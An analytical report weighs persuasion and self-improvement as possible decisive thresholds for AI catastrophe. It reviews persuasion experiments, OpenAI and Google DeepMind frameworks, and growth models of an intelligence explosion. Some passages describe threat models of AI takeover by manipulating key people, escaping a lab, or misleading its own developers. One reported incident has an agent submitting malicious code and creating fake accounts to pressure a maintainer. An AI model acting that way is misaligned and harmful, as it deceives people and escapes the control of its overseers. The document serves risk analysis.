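Altman returned to the subject in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He worried that a model could "accidentally take over the world". If everyone talks to the same model while it keeps learning from them, it might gradually convince them all of something without anyone, including the model, intending it, so there would be no attack to detect. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

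Deliberate persuasion might also be hard to reverse. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework partly because it thought many of the problems need solutions across society. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that people persuaded by a model might not want to undo the harm. A sufficiently persuasive model could even convince its developers that it was not very persuasive.

One objection is that people can learn to distrust AI persuasion. They might dismiss any argument that sounds AI-generated, or rely on software to filter out manipulation. LeCun expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant, at least as clever as the attacker, that blocks manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks junk mail.

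Distrust has not worked well as a defence so far. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. LeCun's filter also has a weakness. It protects people only if it is trustworthy, and it closely resembles the assistant that Barnes fears, one that decides what its user sees and whose judgement the user no longer checks.

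Too much distrust would also do damage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that people might come to resist all arguments, including sound ones, and so ignore important new ideas. Kokotajlo's main concern is similar. He expects persuasion tools and the defences against them to improve together gradually, while society's collective reasoning gets somewhat worse. Even a modest decline would make it harder to notice and solve other problems, including dangerous AI.

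### The kind of persuasion the argument requires

Convincing messages and successful chats with strangers would not give an AI system control of anything important. Shifting a whole population's views could do great harm, but it would probably be slow enough for rivals to respond. Barnes judged the danger from persuasion without AI systems that pursue their own goals to be perhaps a tenth of the danger from such systems. Kokotajlo gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools were the more important problem.

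The claim that persuasion alone could bring about a catastrophe therefore rests mainly on the third kind, which is getting particular people to do things that are forbidden or against their own interests while their colleagues object. How much of this a system would need depends on its plan. Escaping from a laboratory might take a single lapse by one person, whereas running a government through its leader would require the leader to stay loyal through months of bad news and contrary advice.

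Either plan also requires someone to choose the right people and approach them in the right order. The AI in TakeOverBench's takeover scenario, *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, therefore has long-horizon planning as well as skill with words. A model that was superb at persuasion but could not plan would need a person to supply the plan, and any catastrophe would depend on what that person wanted.

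## How persuasive AI is and where a threshold could be drawn

The main experiments on AI persuasion since late 2024 have involved more than 100,000 participants. In a short text conversation, the best models now change opinions more than expert human persuaders do. Most of the change fades within months, and chatbots change opinions far less when people are using them for their own purposes. The case for treating persuasion as the decisive threshold depends on AI being able to persuade people to break a serious rule or risk their job, which none of these experiments tested.

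### Opinions after one conversation

Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect was still there two months later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study since then, examined what makes a model persuasive. In it, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. In the average set-up, a conversation of about nine minutes moved opinion by 9.4 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it wrote.

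Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than later training. Ten times more training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than 1 point. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. The first model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer who tests only the standard version of a model could therefore underestimate how persuasive a determined campaign could make it, and a threshold based on training compute would not cover the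 small model.

Of the instructions tested, telling the model to supply facts and evidence moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. Nearly 30% of the claims made in such conversations were inaccurate.

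The falsehoods do not seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making many claims in a conversation, so a model could mislead people on a large scale even if no one built it to deceive.

In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues also found that models persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study discussed below, reports that the experiments took place in the United States, Canada and Poland.

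### AI against human persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned money for persuading others. The 1,242 participants were either persuaders or quiz takers. Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct ones. Claude or a human persuader argued by text for the correct answer on some questions and for the wrong answer on others.

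Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for human persuaders. When the argument was for a wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with humans. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so Claude misled people on roughly another 15% of questions, and the human persuaders on about another 8%.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about 1 point with each quiz question, mainly because people became harder to mislead. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Rejecting a human persuader's wrong answer in the same way made no clear difference. The quiz had only ten questions, but the result suggests that deceiving the same person for months could become increasingly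 difficult for a model.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers 18,978 conversations and involves much stronger human persuaders. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy questions by vote, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. No individual persuader's estimated effect was as large as the AI average.

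The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' pace and message length. Normally it wrote almost 300 words at a time, with no noticeable delay, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it had to write about 50 words at a time and wait a minute and a half before each message, it made about 12.

AI's persuasive advantage therefore seems to come largely from the volume of information it provides, and less from insight into people. If so, the advantage may be smallest where more information does not help. For example, an engineer who refuses to switch off a chemical plant's safety system usually already knows the relevant facts, so supplying more of them may not change the engineer's mind.

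### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion also doesn't reliably predict what people will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The models raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

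The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight methods for getting people to sign. Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the cause, whereas the effect on signing came mainly from existing supporters. A developer who measures only opinions could therefore miss a model that is unusually good at getting sympathisers to act.

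In the last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 also persuaded people to donate more than professional fundraisers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a group that had neither conversation, participants gave about 21 pence more after talking to Claude and about 7 pence more after talking to a fundraiser. Four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

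A signature and 21 pence are small sacrifices. The models had much less success with the most laborious task in the petition experiments, which was clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money. People made 2.3 extra clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically clear once the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. One dull task is weak evidence, but it is a reason for caution in assuming that models that can persuade people to sign a petition could also persuade them to commit sabotage.

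### From one conversation to an electorate

A chatbot can have a large effect on individual users and still have only a small effect on an election. Suppose a campaign's chatbot raises support for its candidate by 10 percentage points among the people who talk to it, 5% of voters talk to it, and a third of the effect lasts until polling day. The candidate's vote share rises by 10 × 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.17 percentage points. If 10 million people vote, that is about 17,000 votes, enough to decide only a very close election.

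Because the three numbers multiply, doubling the share of voters reached helps the campaign as much as doubling the effect of each conversation. But the share reached has more room to grow. It could rise twentyfold, while the effect per conversation could rise at most tenfold, to 100 points. If half of all voters talked to the chatbot, the total would move by about 1.7 points.

The assumption that a third of the effect lasts is reasonable for a month but too high for a longer campaign. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a follow-up five to ten months after the contest with the debaters, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. If a seventh of the effect lasted, the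 total in the example would rise by only 0.07 points.

These experiments paid people to talk about politics, so they cannot show how many would do so unpaid. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to find out by recruiting 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use a purpose-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one group unknowingly received a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

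Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved participants' views by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely their views varied). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one survey question as an imaginary vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted that vote by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which could easily have been chance.

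Velez and colleagues had picked basic income, a subject close to everyday worries about work and money, but few chances to mention it arose. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% of the group never saw one. Those who did changed their views only slightly more than the group as a whole, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

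Some people also noticed the persuasion. Users of the persuasive chatbot were somewhat more likely than users of the ordinary one to call their chatbot biased, and were less willing to keep using it. If the chatbot argued more often or more forcefully, the persuasion would probably be easier to detect. Outsiders could also look for it by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political.

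The field experiment is the closest test so far of the fear, raised by Barnes and others, that a trusted assistant could gradually steer its users. It counts against the idea that a company could do this easily by changing a chatbot's instructions. It is much weaker evidence about a companion someone is emotionally attached to, because participants had used this chatbot for only a few weeks and its instructions were deliberately restrained. Velez and colleagues also did not train a model specifically to persuade, as a company could.

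### OpenAI's persuasion levels and their removal

OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. A model reached Medium if its content was about as effective as what people typically write, High if it was as effective as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI said it would release only models that scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing any that still scored Critical.

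By that scale, current models are probably above Medium, since they are more persuasive than professional persuaders in text conversations. It is almost impossible to say whether any model has reached High. Someone who changes a whole country usually has followers, an office or a movement, and good timing, and experiments that compare messages or conversations can't test whether a model matches all that.

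OpenAI removed its persuasion category in April 2025. It argued that many of the problems needed solutions across society, and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures suit a propaganda campaign run through ChatGPT, where OpenAI can see the accounts and close them. But none of them is a capability threshold, so they would not oblige OpenAI to delay a model that tests showed was too persuasive. They would also do little about a model that manipulated OpenAI's own staff before release.

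Mowshowitz's main criticism is that people whom a model had persuaded might not want to undo the harm, which challenges OpenAI's belief that society could respond in time. The evidence since then is mixed. AI models overtook expert persuaders within about a year of the removal, which makes the decision look badly timed, but the field experiment supports the view that mass persuasion would be slow and fairly visible. Persuasion is also partly covered again, because the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators includes harmful manipulation.

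### Google DeepMind's harmful manipulation level

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation to its framework. The current version, from April 2026, keeps it. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

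For a model at this level, Google recommends security strong enough to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends much stronger security for a model that could fully automate AI research. Google reasons that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself, so expensive security would slow innovation for too little benefit. It recommends the same moderate security for models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so it does not treat manipulation as a lesser danger than those.

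The reasoning works for a campaign to change the views of millions, but less well for a single act by a well-placed person, which could take an afternoon and be impossible to reverse. Google also places the level in the misuse part of its framework. It deals separately with models that might undermine human control by themselves, and there it looks at stealth and at how well a model understands its situation.

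Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tests for the level. The company recruited 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a model instructed to win them over to a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with arguments for one side. The testers then measured how people's opinions changed and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

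Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results were not close to the alert threshold. Google has since released Gemini 4, so these results are more useful for understanding the method than for judging its current models.

Akbulut and colleagues extended the test to 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India, and added decisions about money and health. In the finance study, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health study, they chose between two invented food supplements. Gemini 3 Pro was most effective on finance and least effective on health, where it sometimes did worse than the flashcards. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries. A low score on one subject in one country is therefore weak evidence that a model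 is safe on other subjects or in other countries.

The study also found that manipulating more often did not reliably make the model more influential. When the researchers explicitly told the model to use manipulative techniques on questions of public policy, it used them in 30.3% of its replies. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive, the figure was 8.8%. Yet the two versions changed beliefs and behaviour on public policy about equally often, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Counting manipulative replies measures how prone a model is to manipulate, so a threshold based on that count could miss a model that persuades people very effectively with ordinary arguments.

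The places where a developer might draw a line differ widely in how much anyone knows about them:

| Possible threshold | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Persuades strangers by text better than experts do | Models have crossed it | Reveals little about lasting change or costly actions |
| Changes far more votes per dollar than professional campaigners, as Karnofsky proposes | Conversations are effective, but the cost of getting voters to have them is unclear | Depends on reach as well as on the model |
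| Matches a country-wide change agent (OpenAI, 2023) | No direct test | Too vague to measure |
| Changes beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm (Google) | Gemini 3 Pro was well below the alert threshold in 2025 | Tests use only small stakes |
| Gets a particular person to break a serious rule | No experiment described here tests it | Researchers cannot ethically run the real case |

For mass persuasion, votes changed per dollar is probably the most useful of these measures, if it includes the cost of reaching people and counts only lasting changes. It would still miss a model's ability to manipulate one well-placed employee, so that ability needs a separate threshold.

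### Why researchers cannot test the dangerous case

Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment on people would be indefensible, so their participants chose between invented supplements and risked at most a bonus of a few dollars. No ethics committee would let a researcher test whether a model can talk an engineer into disabling a real safety system. Hacking is much easier to test, because testers can build a copy of a computer network and let the model attack it.

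Some researchers use a second AI model to play the target. This is useful for measuring how often a model attempts manipulation, and Google DeepMind uses it for that purpose. It is a poor way to measure whether manipulation succeeds, because success means changing a real person's mind or behaviour. A simulated engineer doesn't risk his job or his relationships with colleagues, and how easily he is persuaded depends on the model playing him and its instructions.

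Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with simulated users than with real people. A model might also detect that its target is not a person. Researchers could check a simulation against human results, but only for low-stakes actions such as signing petitions, and success at those may not predict success at high-stakes ones.

Some tests could come closer without doing harm. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails. A developer could similarly ask employees to agree to let a model try, at some point during the year, to talk them into breaking a rule that is harmless to break. Agreeing would put them on guard, so the test might underestimate the danger, but they would have real colleagues and reputations to protect. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to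 test higher-stakes situations, including conversations about deeply held beliefs.

Accidents can also provide evidence that researchers would not get approval to collect. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The incident shows that an agent may try social pressure on a real person to achieve another goal, but because the institute reported no resulting harm, it is not evidence that such pressure works.

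## The argument that self-improvement is the decisive threshold

A persuasive AI system would need people to act for it. A system that could improve itself, or do the work of the people who build AI, might soon lead to systems that surpassed people at persuasion, hacking and much else, although it would gain no direct control over anyone from this ability alone. Whether this happens depends largely on how far AI can improve while the supply of computer chips stays the same. Researchers have built several economic models to estimate this.

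### Self-modification and automated AI research

Self-improvement covers two abilities. In self-modification, a system changes its own weights, code or surrounding software. In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of an AI company's research staff, usually to build a later model. A system may have only one of these abilities. For example, a coding agent that rewrites its own tools may be unable to train a better language model.

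In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help it achieve its goal. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible way to build one before capable language-model agents arrived. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a related, practical system that tests changes instead of proving that they help. The system keeps an archive of coding agents and repeatedly picks some of them as parents. Each parent rewrites part of its own code to produce a new agent, which the system tests and then adds to the archive or discards. The agents cannot change the outer process, which chooses the parents and maintains the archive.

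Later systems loosen some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a software problem. Another successor, Hyperagents, can also modify the procedure it uses to make modifications.

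These systems mostly change code. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes a method called SEAL, in which a model helps change its own weights. The model reads a passage and writes training data from it, sometimes with settings for the training run. The researchers train the model on that data, test it, and reward it for writing data that improved its results. When the model had to answer questions about a passage it could no longer see, its score rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. Its own data also worked better than data written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But the model controls only the data and settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model's edit to itself could in principle be any code, whereas SEAL fixes the method of updating the weights.

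AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, is closer to automated AI research. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that it keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model makes altered copies of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores them. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), another survey, lists AlphaEvolve's uses in data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the low-level code that multiplies matrices, an operation AI training depends on. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive cuts of that size.

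In all three of the 2025 systems, people kept an important part of the self-improvement loop fixed, and none of the systems came close to runaway improvement. The case for a decisive threshold now rests mainly on automated research, which has advanced much further since then. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) notes that Anthropic reported Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

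### Good's argument, premise by premise

I. J. Good's argument of 1965 is the ancestor of nearly all later versions. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
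5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first step is a definition, and it is stricter than the argument needs. A machine that surpassed people only at AI research could start the same process, even if it were worse than people at law or cooking. The second and third steps are hard to dispute, but a machine has to be built as well as designed. Even a brilliant chip design needs a factory, and new factories take years to build. For this reason, Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a version in which the hardware stays the same and all progress comes from better software, including training methods, data and the programs around a model.

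The argument is weakest in moving from the fourth step to the fifth. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 points better on some scale of ability, that machine adds another 5 points, the next adds 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. The gains could also stay the same size but take longer and longer to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if progress has to wait for something AI cannot supply.

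### When progress speeds up

Economists already had a model for this kind of question, because research in most fields needs more and more effort to keep up the same pace. Applied to AI, it says that software improves at the rate

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

Here S is the quality of the software, R is the amount of research effort, and a is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

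With a fixed team of human researchers, R is constant. The percentage growth of S is then proportional to S^(−β), which falls as S rises, so progress slows. Companies have avoided this by hiring more people and buying more chips.

If AI does the research, R grows along with S, because better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with S gives a percentage growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is below 1, growth slows, because the difficulty of finding new ideas increases faster than the AI researchers improve.

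The time needed for each doubling of S changes by a factor of 2^(β−λ). With λ = 1 and r = 1.2, β is about 0.83, so each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before. With r = 0.7, β is about 1.43 and each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes one month, the results are as follows:

| r | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take |
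|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 months | 14.5 months | 53.5 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.63 months | 0.35 months | 6.3 months |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the total time is finite, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. Infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over nine months. Real software cannot become infinitely good, so something outside the equation would have to stop the process.

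A value of r below 1 still leaves some cause for concern. At r = 0.7, there would be more than five doublings in the first year, at a time when AI could already do all the research. Eth and Davidson judge this to be about as much as AI now gains in a year, including the growth in hardware.

Setting λ to 1 probably exaggerates the difference between the two cases. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that researchers working in parallel duplicate much of one another's work and that computing power for experiments carries half the weight in research. With their middle values, each doubling at r = 1.2 takes about 0.97 times as long as the last. If the first took a month, the whole series would last about 29 months, compared with nine with λ = 1.

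### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because it also applies to human research. r is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r, most from the research group Epoch. For training image-recognition models, the central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it was 0.8, and for programs that solve certain logic problems it was 3.5.

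Most of these figures count only efficiency, meaning the same result with less computation. Eth and Davidson raised them to allow for software that makes models more capable, which gave about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because all the data came from years when researchers' computing power was growing. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all AI research, hardware stays constant and people do not intervene.

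Davidson and Houlden started from the same figure of 1.4 and adjusted it step by step:

| Consideration | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training, such as prompting | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No new, larger scale of hardware on which to find easy gains | 1.7 |
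| Gains become harder as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6. The starting figure is based on some data, but the adjustments are partly guesswork and are large compared with the gap between 1.2 and 1. Leaving out either of the two upward adjustments would bring the result below 1.

They also assume that r falls to zero at the limit of what software can do, which they place between 6 and 16 factors of ten beyond the first fully automated research. If r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to that limit, after one to three factors of ten of improvement. Progress would then begin to slow, but from a very high speed. Davidson and Houlden expect full automation to make software progress about eight times faster at first, with a range from 2 to 32. They see about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent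 rates would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

The initial speed of progress is easy to confuse with the value of r. Patel reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. This large speed-up is compatible with r below 1, since a process can become faster once without continuing to accelerate.

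Two papers from the autumn of 2026 use newer data. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, since coding agents appeared, AI research has become about 9% more productive for each point a model gains on Epoch's capability index. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if the increase were at least 15% per point. They stress that their estimate is rough and that the increase per point has been rising.

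Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that a single measure of research effort equates a large enough group of weak researchers with one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli argues that no number of first-year students would have produced the research behind OpenAI's first GPT models, and therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

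An explosion therefore requires a return above 1 on both. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error, and an explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency gains differ about tenfold, so better data on that rate would do more to settle the question than better data on any other input to the model.

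### Whether experiments would hold research back

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which is the most disputed part of the subject. Researchers test their ideas by training models. If each promising idea needs one large experiment and a company can run 100 a month, a million AI researchers will still test only 100 ideas a month. In the growth model, R would stop rising with S, and progress would slow.

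Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. A larger shift in a company's spending towards the input that has become cheaper indicates that the two inputs can replace each other more easily. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits progress.

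Their first estimate was 2.58, which would allow an explosion. Their second estimate, which counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best model, was about zero. The two results differ because the best models kept growing. The price of computation fell, but the price of a large experiment rose faster than salaries. Better algorithms would not help in the second case, because companies would use them to make their best models more powerful, and the experiments would have to keep pace.

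The data cannot show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much on research computing as on training its models. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed much.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think that AI researchers could work around a shortage of computing power. Software that trains models with less computing power also reduces the amount that experiments need. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones, and OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. With abundant labour, researchers could also catch faulty experiments before running them and stop others once the answer was clear. Improvements to prompting, or to the software around a model, need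 few large experiments.

Davidson and Houlden use an elasticity of 1, which lies between the extremes. In their model, replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast provides 900 times as much labour but speeds up progress only about 15 times. They also cite a survey in which AI researchers thought they would work about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, which suggests that a shortage would slow progress but not stop it. But the researchers were imagining a single cut, while an explosion would require labour to outgrow computing power by a widening margin, which nobody has experienced. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose sceptical analysis Davidson and Houlden discuss, doubted in 2025 that an explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

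The answer may also differ between kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits progress. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can never fall below half its original level. A shortage of computing power would give companies, and perhaps AI systems themselves, a strong reason to obtain more.

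Time is another possible constraint, since training a leading model can take months. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion more than prevent it, because a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten each run. If the first run took two months and each later one took three quarters as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into eight months. But the company couldn't also use those same gains to improve the model.

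### Current forecasts

These uncertainties help explain why well-informed people still disagree about the timing. Earlier in 2026 Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In about two years, AI had gone from failing at school competitions to settling famous open problems, without needing to ask deep new questions of its own. Patel thinks this kind of ability suits AI research even better. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a method works, so searching through thousands of ideas would be very valuable.

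The critic Cindy Wu replied that most of the difficulty is in defining a measure of progress that a system cannot game. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist, such as pretraining loss or how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. Loss is a weak example, given Kaplan's evidence that models with almost the same loss can differ clearly in ability. The video game is a better example because success requires learning something new.

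Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. He accepts that AI will speed up research, but sees too little evidence that the feedback would continue through many orders of magnitude if computing power stayed fixed. Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, put the chance at more than 50%.

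The gap is smaller than it looks, since Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that even the lower figure is high enough for society to need a serious plan. The growth models do not settle the question, because Tadepalli's result is close to an even chance and omits the constraint that most worries sceptics.

### A gateway to the other abilities

If an explosion did occur, it would matter because general improvements in AI tend to carry over from one task to others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also worked for writing text and generating images. Patel expects discoveries made by AI to carry over in the same way. A company that automated its research to build a better coding assistant could end up with a model that is also much better at hacking and persuasion. No other candidate has such broad effects. A persuasive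 model might talk people into giving it money or access, but that would not make it better at biology.

Davidson and Houlden give an example that starts with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Six years' worth of progress at recent rates might turn them into 30 million that are far better than any expert and think 120 times as fast as a person. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI researchers could also speed up technology in general, and that new technology could then bring a rapid and sustained expansion of industry.

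Self-improvement could speed up some dangerous capabilities more than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could become superb at making training cheaper, where a computer can check each result in minutes, while improving slowly at work whose results take months to appear. Lasting persuasion may be among the slow ones, because data on whether people stay persuaded are slow to collect. Hacking is probably among the fastest to check, since an attack on a test machine either works or fails. Automated research might therefore lead to dangerous hacking well before it led to the kind of persuasion that could get an engineer to switch off a safety system.

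### From faster research to actual harm

Even if self-improvement greatly sped up AI progress, a catastrophe would still require misuse or misalignment, along with affordances that let a model act. A company could make ten years of progress in one, keep the resulting models on its own machines, and use them only to prove theorems. Anyone who calls self-improvement decisive is therefore also relying on an argument about what the improved systems would do.

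Faster progress makes the second argument harder to check in time. Eth and Davidson warn that safeguards suited to one level of technology could quickly become inadequate. In the earlier example of a model gaining 5 points a month, progress five times as fast could take the score from zero to beyond the dangerous level between two assessments, so no alert threshold would be low enough. The company would have to test every few weeks, or make its research wait for the tests.

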